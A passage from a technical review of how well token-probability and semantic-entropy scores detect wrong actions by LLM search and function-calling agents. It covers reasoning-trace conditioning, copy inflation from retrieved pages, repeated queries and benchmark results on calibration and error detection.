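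Later studies found a smaller advantage for semantic entropy over ordinary entropy. Aichberger and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.690 for semantic entropy, 0.707 for its discrete version and 0.677 for ordinary entropy, compared with 0.721 for the total NLL of one greedy answer. On full-sentence answers, semantic entropy averaged 0.57, the discrete version 0.61 and ordinary entropy 0.56, even though grouping by meaning should help most there, because full sentences allow more ways to phrase an answer. Farquhar and colleagues used three of the same datasets, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies' results.

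How well semantic entropy works may depend partly on how it tests whether answers are equivalent. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested it on 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of them with questions about images. With a standard entailment model judging equivalence, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.610, below the 0.640 from averaging the token entropies of a single greedy answer. When they replaced only the entailment model with one they had trained to recognise equivalent answers, semantic entropy's average rose to 0.726. Ignoring differences in wording is therefore useful, but a poor test of equivalence can outweigh the benefit.

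Even a perfect test would not detect an error that the model makes consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Wrong answers varied slightly more in meaning than right ones, but models often repeated the misconception with confidence. Similarly, an agent that is sure Saarinen designed the Sydney Opera House may phrase its mistaken query in many ways. Grouping those queries by meaning would correctly remove the uncertainty about wording, but it would also make the wrong decision look even more certain.

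### When two queries are the same action

Whether two of an agent's actions are equivalent depends on what they do. Lin and colleagues note that different database queries can return the same result, while identical calls to a program can return different results if the environment has changed. Both can also happen with web searches. "Jørn Utzon education" and "where did Jørn Utzon study" may return the same pages, but "Jan Utzon education", which differs from the first query by one word, is about Jørn's son, who is also an architect.

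Whether two wordings are equivalent also depends on the goal, as Lin and colleagues note for browsing. "Jørn Utzon education" and "Jørn Utzon biography" are interchangeable if the agent needs the name of his university, since either should find an encyclopedia entry. If it needs to know who taught him, the first may be much better. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem with answers. A model asked when a television service launched sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. Their program put these in different groups and reported high uncertainty, although the difference probably did not matter for that question.

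Two possible actions can also differ in meaning when the agent has no doubt about the plan. When Farquhar and colleagues resampled the sentences of a biography, the new sentences often covered another topic, such as family instead of profession. The model was uncertain about the order of the facts, not the facts themselves. To avoid this problem, they turned each claim into a question and measured the semantic entropy of the answers. Similarly, an agent that has to look up two facts may be equally likely to start with either one. The entropy over meanings is then 0.69 nats, the same as for the choice between Utzon and Saarinen, even though the agent will run both searches and either order would work.

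A researcher therefore has to choose how fine to make the groups. If every string has its own group, the entropy over meanings equals the policy entropy, and if all strings share one group, it is zero. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) uses broad groups. Its agent can call one of 16 tools or write a reply, so the paper computes entropy over 17 options, with a maximum of 2.83 nats. Grouping by tool avoids the effects of free-form wording and fixed formatting. But if a research agent has only one search tool, a query about Utzon and one about Saarinen would count as the same action. Including the parsed arguments makes the groups finer, though this works better for structured function calls than for free-text queries.

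### Comparing tests of equivalence

Entailment is the most established test, and it can work well for answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that their test was right about equivalence 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage. Hoche and colleagues tested harder pairs, such as "It is Paris" and a much longer sentence with the same content. An entailment model gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29, where equivalent answers should score near 1. Search queries suit these models even less, because "Jørn Utzon education" is not a statement that can be true or false. A program could first rewrite each query as a statement of the information the agent is searching for, but the rewriting could introduce errors.

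Embedding similarity works on any text, including fragments such as search queries. But texts on the same topic have similar embeddings even when they disagree. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, the average similarity between the two versions was 0.91. A query about the wrong member of the Utzon family could therefore have nearly the same embedding as the correct query, so high similarity is weak evidence that two queries would find the same information.

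Hoche and colleagues also used embeddings, but their model takes the question as input along with each answer. They sampled answers from a language model and had another model mark them as correct or incorrect. Training moved the embeddings of correct answers to the same question closer together and moved those of incorrect answers away. Including the question raised the average AUROC of one uncertainty measure from 0.742 to 0.759, and comparing answers this way was about thirty times as fast as using entailment. A version for agents would need a different source of training pairs, because two successful queries can mean different things.

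The trained model can also adjust a score computed from a single output. Hoche and colleagues used it to give more weight to tokens that carry the answer and less to those that vary between paraphrases. This raised the AUROC of the average token entropy from 0.640 to 0.678. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the AUROC fell from 0.738 to 0.699. Those questions are the most like a research agent's tasks, so the gain may not carry over to search queries.

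Result overlap compares the pages that queries return. If two queries return five pages each and share four, the overlap is four out of six distinct pages, or 0.67. A difference in wording or in a name, such as Jørn versus Jan Utzon, lowers the overlap only if it changes the results. Overlap can also group queries that entailment would separate. "Saarinen Sydney Opera House" and "Utzon Sydney Opera House" name different architects, but they may return mostly the same pages, which would correct the agent's mistake about the architect.

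However, the agent has to run every sampled query to measure the overlap, which takes time and is unsafe for actions that change something, such as a purchase. Overlap also does not divide queries neatly into groups. If queries count as equivalent when they share at least three of their five pages, query A can be equivalent to B, and B to C, while A and C share only one page. Two queries with no pages in common can still be equivalent for the task if both sets of pages name the university where Utzon studied.

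*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) has an agent answer the same question several times with web search and groups the final answers by meaning. Two queries that lead to the same answer then don't count as a disagreement, even if they found different pages. But if the answers differ, the cause could be the choice of query, weak evidence or the way the model read the results, so the spread of answers cannot be attributed to a single decision.

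## How earlier reasoning and copied text change the score

Each token probability in the score depends on all the text before the token, including the question, the search results, earlier queries and the reasoning trace the agent has just written. If the trace ends with a plan to look up Jørn Utzon, a query about Utzon gets a high probability, no matter how many other plans the model could have made.

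### The uncertainty that a trace absorbs

Let $s$ be the context just before the agent starts to reason at some step, and let $z$ be the trace it then writes. The probability of an action before any reasoning is an average over all possible traces, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\, \pi(a \mid s, z) \,\big].$$

For one trace and one action, the negative log-probability splits into two parts:

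$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) = -\log \pi(a \mid s, z) + \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s, z)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The first part is the total NLL that a program computes from the action's tokens. The second part grows with how much the trace raised the action's probability. Averaging both sides over all traces and actions gives

$$H(A \mid s) = H(A \mid Z, s) + I(A; Z \mid s).$$

The left side is the marginal entropy, the spread of the agent's actions before it reasons. The first term on the right is the conditional entropy, the average spread that remains once the trace is written. The last term is the mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the action from knowing the trace, which is never negative. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, applies the same identity to prompts and reasoning instead of reasoning and actions. It uses the identity to separate how much an agent's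 reasoning varies within one prompt from how much it depends on the prompt.

Suppose a question describes an architect without naming him, and four candidates fit equally well. The model picks one at random in its trace, then writes a five-token query about him with probability 0.99. The query's total NLL is 0.01 nats and its score is 0.002, which suggests near certainty. Before the trace, the same query had a probability of 0.25 and a total NLL of 1.39 nats. If the other three queries share the remaining 0.01 of probability equally, the average entropy after the trace is 0.07 nats, so the trace accounts for 1.32 of the original 1.39 nats of uncertainty.

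The missing uncertainty is in the trace, at the token where the model first names an architect. Scoring the trace and the query together would include it, but the other tokens would contribute much more to the score. If a trace has 200 tokens that average 0.3 nats, its total NLL is 60 nats, of which the choice of architect contributes 1.39. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) rejects the joint probability of reasoning and answer because many tokens in a trace are there only for grammar or coherence.

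In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) used a small model to score text written by a larger coding agent. They found the same drop from reasoning to action, with high entropy in the reasoning and sharply lower entropy in the tool call. They used these token statistics to predict whether the agent's code would run without errors. On one benchmark, the AUROC was 0.76 when they computed the statistics separately for reasoning and action, and 0.71 when they pooled all the tokens.

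### Estimating the entropy before reasoning

Computing $\pi(a \mid s)$ exactly would require summing over every possible trace, which is even less feasible than summing over every possible query. An operator can instead estimate it by sampling new traces from the same starting context and averaging the probability that each one gives to the query. In the example, if three of ten new traces end with the same architect, the estimated probability is 0.30 and the total NLL is 1.21 nats, close to the true 1.39. There is a 6% chance that none of the ten do, which would give an estimate of 5.7 nats. The operator has to leave out the original trace because it is certain to give a high probability to the query it led to.

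This requires ten extra traces per step, and reasoning already takes up most of a research agent's time. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) argues that such extra computation is worthwhile when a model answers mathematics and coding problems. A single sampled output shows only one line of reasoning, so the paper aggregates over many outputs and examines the distribution of answers.

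The choice between the marginal and the conditional quantity depends on the purpose. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a query's answer before any particular reasoning from uncertainty about whether the answer is reliable given the reasoning that occurred, and studies the second. An operator needs the marginal entropy to know whether a second run would look up a different architect. Judging whether this particular line of reasoning is sound requires a measure conditional on the trace, but a low NLL means only that the query is a likely continuation of that trace.

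### A trace can leave the agent less certain

The identity implies that reasoning cannot raise entropy on average, but a particular trace can. Suppose 80% of traces lead to query A with certainty, and the other 20% reveal an ambiguity that leaves A and B equally likely. Before reasoning, A has a probability of 0.9 and the entropy is 0.33 nats. Entropy rises to 0.69 nats after a trace that reveals the ambiguity, but the average over all traces is 0.14 nats.

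Zhong and colleagues correctly state the inequality as an average over traces, but then conclude that access to a reasoning trace reduces uncertainty about the action. An agent at a given step has only one trace, and that trace can raise entropy. Traces that do so may be the most useful ones, because they show that the first idea was doubtful.

The inequality also doesn't quite cover their experiment. It compares actions after a trace with the average over all traces, but they compared actions after a trace with actions from a model that skipped reasoning, whose policy can differ from that average. A model told to act at once might copy the user's question into the search box 99% of the time. If allowed to reason, it might notice several possible approaches and still be undecided between two of them when it starts the query. The rise in log-probability they measured, which was larger for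 Search than for Visit, is therefore an empirical finding about their models and does not follow from the theorem alone.

### Reasoning that makes wrong choices look certain

When models reason before answering multiple-choice exams, much of the fall in entropy does not come from better choices. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, instructing them once to answer directly and once to reason first. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and the increase was larger when that option was wrong.

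Accuracy also improved, so some extra confidence was justified. But expected calibration error rose for five of the seven models (from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B) and fell slightly for the other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. When Fu and colleagues looked only at questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, calibration error rose for all seven, though only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. The models date from 2024, and the effect was much larger in the smaller ones.

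Calibration can worsen while the ranking stays intact, but *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found that the ranking also worsened in models that answer questions about images. The study tested several uncertainty measures with and without reasoning, including perplexity, which ranks outputs exactly as the mean NLL does, and agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio (0 for random ranking, 1 for perfect) for an eight-billion-parameter model.

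| Task | Perplexity, direct | Perplexity, after reasoning | Agreement, direct | Agreement, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| General knowledge | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Expert exams | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Mathematics | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

With reasoning, perplexity became a worse guide on all four tasks, including the exams and mathematics, where reasoning made the model more accurate. Agreement among ten sampled answers became a better guide on three of the four. Each sample includes its own reasoning trace, so agreement reflects variation across traces, which a single answer's probability does not. In a version of the model trained to reason, perplexity's ratio on mathematics was slightly negative, so it was no better than discarding answers at random.

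Welch and colleagues attribute the damage to "implicit answer conditioning". By the time the model writes its answer, the trace has usually reached a conclusion, so the answer's tokens are easy to predict whether or not the conclusion is right. To test this, they took 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the trace contained the exact answer, masked every mention of it, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ratio for perplexity rose from 0.08 to 0.44, close to the 0.47 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.15. On mathematics, random masking did considerable harm, so the test is less conclusive there.

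A search agent often ends its trace by stating the query it is about to write, which could easily raise the query's score. An operator could check for this by masking the query's words in the trace and scoring the query again. Masking would remove only explicit mentions, so three paragraphs of reasoning in favor of Utzon would still make his name likely.

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) measures how much a reasoning chain reduces the model's uncertainty about the known correct answer, rather than about the answer the model chose. A chain therefore doesn't score well merely for making the model commit to an answer. This works for benchmark questions with a reference answer, but search steps rarely have one.

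### Copy inflation in search agents

Retrieved documents can have a similar effect, because an agent can copy from a page in its context. Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, call this copy inflation. They were trying to explain why DeepConf, a method designed for models that reason without tools, helped search agents so little. DeepConf has a model attempt a question several times and takes a vote on the answer, weighted towards confident attempts.

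At each position, DeepConf averages the negative log-probabilities of the k most probable tokens, rather than using the NLL of the token the model wrote. A high value means high confidence, because when one token has most of the probability, the others have very little and their negative log-probabilities are large. With two candidates at 0.5 each the value is 0.69, and with candidates at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 2.31. DeepConf then averages these values over every stretch of 1,024 tokens and weights the whole attempt by the lowest average.

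The main experiment used Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open model trained for web research. The model attempted each of the 830 hard questions in BrowseComp-Plus eight times, searching a fixed collection of documents. Kook and colleagues counted a token as copied if its text appeared anywhere in what the agent had retrieved. Copied tokens had a log-probability 0.50 nats higher on average than uncopied ones, equivalent to a probability about 65% higher. In the median attempt, 93% of the content tokens were copies.

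The 93% figure can overstate how often the agent was quoting, because dozens of retrieved pages will contain most ordinary words and the test also accepts fragments of longer words. In the published counts, the share was 78% among tokens of at least eight characters. Common words are less likely to explain the log-probability gap, which was 0.54 nats with function words removed and 0.62 nats for the longer tokens.

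The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The gap was positive in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, which covered six model families, but it ranged from 0.04 to 0.69 nats. For Tongyi-DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus, the same comparison gave 0.11 nats, while the main experiment gave 0.50.

### What confidence still reveals

On questions that all eight attempts got wrong, average confidence was 87% of its highest level. Kook and colleagues take this to mean that DeepConf cannot tell an impossible question from a solvable one. The percentage exaggerates the problem, because the measure never comes near zero. In the examples they print, scores run from about 6.5 to 8, so a drop to 87% of the highest level spans much of that range.

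Confidence separated correct attempts from wrong ones fairly well when the researchers pooled all the questions, with an AUROC of 0.837. It did worse in a later comparison of ten combinations of models and document collections, where the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.82.

Confidence scores can have a high pooled AUROC and still be useless for weighting votes. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy question have a confidence of 7.0 and seven are right, while all eight at a hard question have a confidence of 6.5 and one is right. The pooled AUROC is 0.875 because confidence is higher on the easy question. But all attempts at the same question get equal weight, so the weighted vote gives the same result as a majority vote. Kook and colleagues found a partial version of this. As the share of copied tokens rose, the proportion of variation in confidence due to differences between attempts at the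 same question fell from 0.39 to 0.20.

### Two tests of causation

Attempts that copy more could differ from the rest in other ways, so Kook and colleagues ran two interventions. In the first, they left copied tokens out of the confidence calculation. The differences between attempts at the same question grew in eight of the ten combinations, as expected if copied tokens were making the scores more alike. But AUROC fell in nine of the ten, in one case from 0.82 to 0.49. The copied tokens contained most of the information about which attempts were right, so an operator can't fix the measure by leaving them out.

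The second intervention replaced each retrieved document with a placeholder. For 100 attempts, the researchers computed the probabilities of the same answer tokens with and without the documents. Without them, log-probability fell by an average of 0.221 nats for copied tokens and 0.106 nats for other tokens. The drop was larger for copied tokens in 82 of the 100 attempts.

This is good evidence that documents raise the probability of text copied from them. It also suggests the effect is smaller than the headline figure of 0.50 nats, because the extra loss for copied tokens was about 0.12 nats. The rest of the original gap could arise because words in retrieved pages tend to be easier to predict anyway. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 0.50 comes from reasoning and the 0.12 from final answers. The agent's own notes on the documents may also have stayed in the context and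 kept some of the copied words likely.

### Retrieval-grounded voting

Kook and colleagues' alternative, retrieval-grounded voting, weights each attempt by how much its final answer overlaps with the documents the agent retrieved, without using token probabilities. The weight is the largest fraction of the answer's distinct words, excluding common ones, found in any one document. If an answer has fifty such words and the best-matching document contains twenty of them, the weight is 0.4.

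On BrowseComp-Plus with Tongyi-DeepResearch, the grounded vote was right on 71.1% of questions, compared with 65.7% for DeepConf and 62.0% for a simple majority. Nearly all the gain came from 122 questions where only one or two of the eight attempts were right. On those questions, the grounded vote found the correct answer 84.4% of the time, compared with 49.2% for DeepConf. Across twenty combinations of models and benchmarks, the grounded vote beat DeepConf in eighteen and tied in two, although in about half of them it led by only one to three questions.

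The method rewards agreement with a source, so it can favor a wrong answer. In 24 of the 26 cases where it rejected an available correct answer, a wrong attempt had found documents on the right topic and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The method also needs a reasonably long answer. When the researchers had another model, gpt-oss-120b, reply with only a name, the grounded vote did no better than DeepConf.

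It would be hard to adapt to a single search query. A query has no results until the agent runs it, and comparing it with documents already in context would favour queries about what those documents already cover. DeepConf also scores the reasoning and answer text of a whole attempt, in windows of 1,024 tokens, rather than single queries, and the measurement of copied tokens covered only reasoning. These results therefore don't directly show that copy inflation lowers the mean NLL of individual actions, but the inference is plausible because actions also contain copied text.

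### Copied page addresses

Copied text affects the score most clearly in page addresses, which the agent usually has to reproduce exactly. Suppose a search returns five pages, the model is equally likely to open any of them, and each address has twenty tokens. The addresses begin the same way and diverge at one token, where the chosen page has a probability of 0.2 and an NLL of 1.61 nats. If the other nineteen tokens each have a probability of 0.999 because they are copied, the whole address has a total NLL of 1.63 and a mean of 0.08. Most readers would take a mean that low as a sign of confidence, even though the model was equally likely to choose any of the five pages.

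If the trace has already named the page, the token where the addresses diverge is also predictable. If its probability is 0.999, the total falls to 0.02 nats and the mean to 0.001. The score then measures little more than the model's ability to copy text. It might still rise if the agent wrote an address from memory, but a program can detect that with certainty by checking whether the address appears in the search results.

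### Repeated queries

An agent's earlier queries also stay in its context. The query "where did Utzon study architecture" scored 0.49 in the earlier example. If it finds nothing useful and the agent writes it again, the model can copy it from the context. If each token then had a probability of 0.95, the second attempt would score 0.05, even though the failed first attempt is good evidence that the query doesn't work.

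Repeated queries appear to be associated with failed searches. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on the BrowseComp-Plus search benchmark. They counted a query as a repeat if it shared at least 85% of its distinct words with the previous query. The weakest agent answered 38% of questions correctly and repeated a query on 5.0% of its moves, while the strongest answered 74% and essentially never repeated one. Across the six agents, the rank correlation between repetition and accuracy was −0.83.

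Six agents are too few to establish much, so Liu and colleagues also compared agents on the same question. An agent with a repeat rate one standard deviation higher was 1.9 points less likely to find a document sufficient for the answer. On the 366 questions where only some agents found such a document, those that did were right 73.8% of the time and the rest 2.2%. Once Liu and colleagues controlled for how many of these documents an agent retrieved, repetition no longer predicted whether its answer was right. The link between repetition and retrieval also lost statistical significance when they controlled for differences between agents, so repetition may be mostly a trait of weaker models.

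Near-identical repeats are too rare to explain most wasted searching. Between 78% and 94% of searches, along with any page visits that followed, added no new relevant documents. Partial reuse is much more common. By Liu and colleagues' categories, between 29% and 56% of queries kept a substantial part of the previous query's wording while adding or dropping something. The most accurate agent did this about half the time. Reused words should be easier to predict whether the new query is a good refinement or a pointless paraphrase, so a low score would not distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues did not record token probabilities, and the effect of reuse on the score has not been measured.

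In one of their cases, a mistaken assumption shaped an agent's whole search. The question asked for the official bird of a state, described through clues about its capital, its population growth and a neighbouring country. The agent GLM 5.1 misread one clue, settled on Uttarakhand in India and interpreted the remaining clues to fit. It answered "Himalayan Monal" after 38 searches, but the correct state was Idaho. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, checked one candidate state after another and found the right bird in 37 searches. Each of GLM 5.1's new queries about Uttarakhand would follow naturally from the text before it, so the score could stay low throughout the search even though the assumption was wrong.

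### Token entropy after a tool result

New text in the context can make a model less certain. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) tracked token entropy in agents that used a search engine or ran Python code. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, often above its level at the start of the task. Search results caused a larger rise than Python output. The researchers' explanation is that retrieved text differs from the model's own reasoning, and that pages of prose leave more possibilities open than a computed number does.

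This finding is compatible with copy inflation because the two concern different tokens. Just after a result arrives, the model can begin interpreting it in many ways. Later, when the model copies a name or an address from the page, the text already in its context leaves fewer likely continuations.

The rise also doesn't last through everything the agent writes next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, averaged token entropy over all the reasoning before a tool call and all the reasoning after it, and had a language model judge whether each call was useful. In one eight-billion-parameter model, average entropy fell by 0.025 nats after useful calls and rose by 0.019 after poor ones. A second model showed a similar difference, but in its search tasks entropy barely changed after useful calls (up by 0.001) and rose by 0.033 after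 poor ones. A change in entropy after a result may therefore reflect the quality of the call that produced it, although these differences are tiny and are averages over many calls.

Uncertain steps also tend to cluster. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025) analysed training runs in *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* and found that 56.5% of high-entropy tool-call turns were next to another one, with some sequences lasting six turns. An operator who sees three high-entropy turns in a row should therefore not treat them as three independent warnings.

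The burst of entropy occurs in the first 10 to 50 tokens an agent writes after a tool result. If the agent reasons before acting, those tokens belong to the reasoning trace, and a score computed from the action alone excludes them. If it acts without reasoning, a short query falls entirely within the burst. Some of the difference in score between actions written with and without reasoning could therefore come from how soon after a tool result the agent writes them.

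## Does the score separate correct single actions from wrong ones?

Length, wording and context all change the score for reasons largely unrelated to whether an action is good. The score could still be useful if wrong actions tend to get higher values. This is easiest to check with function calls, because a program can compare each call with a reference answer.

### Function calls with a known right answer

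Ye and colleagues used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark in which a model receives a request and descriptions of the functions it may call. In the simplest task, the model gets one function and must call it once with the right arguments. Three harder tasks add functions that the request doesn't need, require several calls, or do both. The four tasks have 1,000 requests in total.

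Eight open models, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, answered each request once using greedy decoding. A program parsed the output into function names and arguments and compared these with the reference, so a harmless difference such as an extra space did not count as an error. The researchers left out the 3.4% of outputs that did not parse, since no system could have run them. The table gives the AUROC of several scores, averaged over the models.

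| Score | Tasks needing one call | All answerable tasks | With unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean NLL | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Total NLL | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Largest token NLL | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, exact matching | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Model's verdict on its own call | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Number of tokens | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The last column adds requests that the available function cannot fulfill. The correct response is to make no call, and the researchers kept only the cases where a model made one anyway, so all the added cases are errors.

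Mean NLL is clearly better than guessing. It does nearly as well as total NLL when every request needs one call, but falls behind when some requests need several. Those requests produce longer outputs, and the models got more of them wrong. Accuracy was just under 92% on the simplest task and 79% on the hardest. Total NLL rises with length, so it reflects some of this difference in difficulty, which mean NLL removes by dividing by length. In the last column, token count doesn't predict correctness, and mean NLL is within 0.01 of total NLL. Much of total NLL's lead on the answerable tasks therefore seems to come from length rather than from a better measure of the model's uncertainty.

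AUROC covers every threshold, but an operator would usually reject only the most uncertain calls. For rejection rates up to 30% on the answerable tasks, the prediction-rejection ratio was 0.29 for mean NLL and 0.40 for total NLL. Mean NLL is therefore weaker than its AUROC suggests in the range where an operator would use it.

### Why the mean is overconfident

Ye and colleagues tested calibration by converting the scores into probabilities. For mean NLL, this gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Mean NLL had the worst calibration of the four scores they could test this way, because its probabilities were usually well above the rate of correct calls.

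The average token probability across the eight models was 0.97, although fewer than 90% of the function calls were correct. In answers to Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the average was only 0.71. A function call leaves the model much less freedom, because the prompt lists the function names and the format fixes most of the punctuation. Most tokens in a call have a probability close to 1, and the model is uncertain about fewer than five.

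Suppose a call has 40 tokens, 38 with probability 0.999 and two with probability 0.6. The probability of the whole call is 0.35, and that of its least likely token is 0.60. The geometric mean is 0.97, so the two uncertain tokens hardly affect it. In the experiments, the probability of the whole call understated the chance that the call was correct. The probability of the least likely token was the best calibrated, though it was still slightly too low.

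An operator can correct poor calibration by fitting a curve that maps the score to the observed success rate. But for mean NLL, accuracy was nearly constant over most of the confidence range, so many calls would get about the same corrected probability.

### The extra year

One wrong call by Qwen2.5-7B shows where the uncertainty occurs. The request needed one function call for wars and economic events in France between 1800 and 1900, and two for the market values of Rodin's sculptures *The Thinker* and *The Kiss*. The model chose the right functions and values, but it added "year=1882" to the last call, which was wrong because the sculpture function accepts only a title and an artist.

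The model gave nearly every token a probability close to 1. One of the few less certain tokens was "year", where the error began. Another was the punctuation that opens the list of event types, because the model could have used single quotation marks instead of double ones. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect what the call does, but uncertainty about it raises the mean and the total in the same way as uncertainty about the extra argument.

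Sampling did not reveal the mistake either. The alternatives to "year" were much less likely, so every sampled call repeated the error, and the calls differed only in their quotation marks. Semantic entropy with exact matching would treat those differences as uncertainty. With a correct equivalence test, all the samples fall into one group and the entropy is zero, which wrongly suggests that the call is safe.

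### Scoring only the decisive tokens

Ye and colleagues then scored only the tokens where a different choice could change whether the call is right. These tokens determine whether to make a call, which function to use, which arguments to include, what values to give them, and when to stop adding arguments or calls. In the example, "year" counts, but the punctuation that opens the list does not. The later fragments of a function name don't count either, because the first fragment already determines them. The researchers selected the tokens using simple rules about the format, without using the reference answer. For one model that writes its calls in a different format, the rules kept 54% of the tokens.

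On the answerable tasks, this reduced the calibration error of total NLL from 0.147 to 0.091 and that of the largest token NLL from 0.075 to 0.053. It did not significantly change the calibration error of the mean token NLL.

The ranking did not reliably improve. The average AUROC of total NLL rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but the median change across the eight models was zero. Over ten combinations of tasks, the median change was positive in four, negative in four and zero in two, and none was statistically significant. Mean NLL and the largest token NLL showed the same pattern. This makes sense for the total, since a punctuation mark with probability 0.999 adds almost nothing to it. The prediction-rejection ratio of the total did improve in all ten combinations, for example from 0.40 to 0.44 at rejection rates up to 30%. However, the combinations share requests, so the ten results are not independent,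 and the researchers did not test these gains for significance.

Using the structure of a call improved semantic entropy more consistently. Grouping samples by their parsed function names and arguments, regardless of argument order, raised average AUROC on the answerable tasks from 0.72 to 0.74. The median change was positive in nine of the ten combinations, but significant in only one. An entailment model, the usual tool for grouping answers by meaning, did much worse in a test on one language model, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.75 for exact matching.

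With ten samples, even the improved semantic entropy did not beat total NLL from one greedy output. With 30 samples, or a sampling temperature of 1.5, it matched or slightly beat total NLL on answerable requests, but it still did worse when the test included unanswerable ones.

### What an operator gains by declining calls

If an operator declines the 30% of calls with the highest total NLL over the decisive tokens, accuracy among the remaining calls rises from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest task and from 79% to 86% on the hardest. On the mixtures with unanswerable requests, it rises by about ten percentage points.

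Declining calls to reduce errors also blocks some correct ones. On the hardest task, 21 out of 100 calls are wrong. If the operator declines 30 and runs the other 70, about 10 of those 70 are wrong. The 30 declined calls therefore include about 11 wrong ones and 19 that would have worked. That may be a good trade for bank transfers, but it would be a poor one for web searches, where a failed query wastes a few seconds. Mean NLL would probably do worse, given its lower prediction-rejection ratio.

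Ye and colleagues tested small models on single-turn requests, with all the functions listed in the prompt. They expect their main findings to hold in longer tasks because the format still restricts most tokens, but they did not test this.

### Confident calls to the wrong tool

A stricter test gives a less favourable picture than the AUROC of nearly 0.8 on unanswerable requests. In *T-Lens*, Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the same leaderboard to study calls that no available tool could justify. They tested nine open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in 14 set-ups. For each score, they set the threshold to block 5% of the calls the user needed, then counted how many unjustified calls it stopped. Blocking 5% of all calls at random would stop about 5% of the unjustified ones.

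They also used adapted versions of two other benchmarks, RelyToolBench and MetaTool. The table gives the percentage of unjustified calls that each method stopped.

| Method | Berkeley leaderboard | RelyToolBench | MetaTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 21.0 | 19.5 | 7.8 |
| Total NLL | 20.6 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| Average token entropy | 34.9 | 15.0 | 6.9 |
| Asking the model if its call is right | 37.2 | 19.2 | 34.7 |
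| T-Lens | 52.2 | 55.2 | 16.5 |

Mean log-probability, which ranks calls the same way as mean NLL, missed about four in five unjustified calls on the first two benchmarks. On MetaTool it was barely better than chance. Token entropy did better on the Berkeley requests, but the comparison is uneven because, when a model reasoned first, the researchers computed entropy over the reasoning and log-probability over the call alone. The reasoning may contain doubt that has disappeared by the time the model writes the call.

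In one example, a user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only tool available calculates body mass index. Gemma-3-4B calls it anyway and enters the triangle's height as a person's height. The call's token entropy is higher than that of most needed calls, but not high enough to trigger a block.

T-Lens combines two measures of uncertainty with a measure of whether a tool fits, which it takes from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes before it writes a token. This measure is based on how closely the activations match a pattern associated with words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable". Removing it reduced the share of unjustified calls that T-Lens stopped on RelyToolBench from 55.2% to 43.1%. The activations therefore contain information about unsuitable tools that is not in the token probabilities.

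How well the log-probability of a tool's name separates correct tool choices from wrong ones depends heavily on the model. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations for a new request with its average activations for each tool. Wrong calls were more likely when the request was about equally close to two tools, and this signal had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 across three models. The log-probability of the tool's name was no better than chance for Gemma 3 4B, but it beat the activation measure for Llama 3.1 8B.

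### Low correlation in answers from memory

Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, tested the same kind of score on question answering. They generated questions from technical documents and encyclopedia articles, then had models answer without seeing the source text. Their confidence measure was the geometric mean token probability, which ranks answers the same way mean NLL does. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference phrase.

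For one Llama model on 2,860 questions, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.208. Accuracy rose from 1.0% in the least confident tenth of answers to 24.1% in the most confident tenth. Average confidence was 0.65, while overall accuracy was 7.3%.

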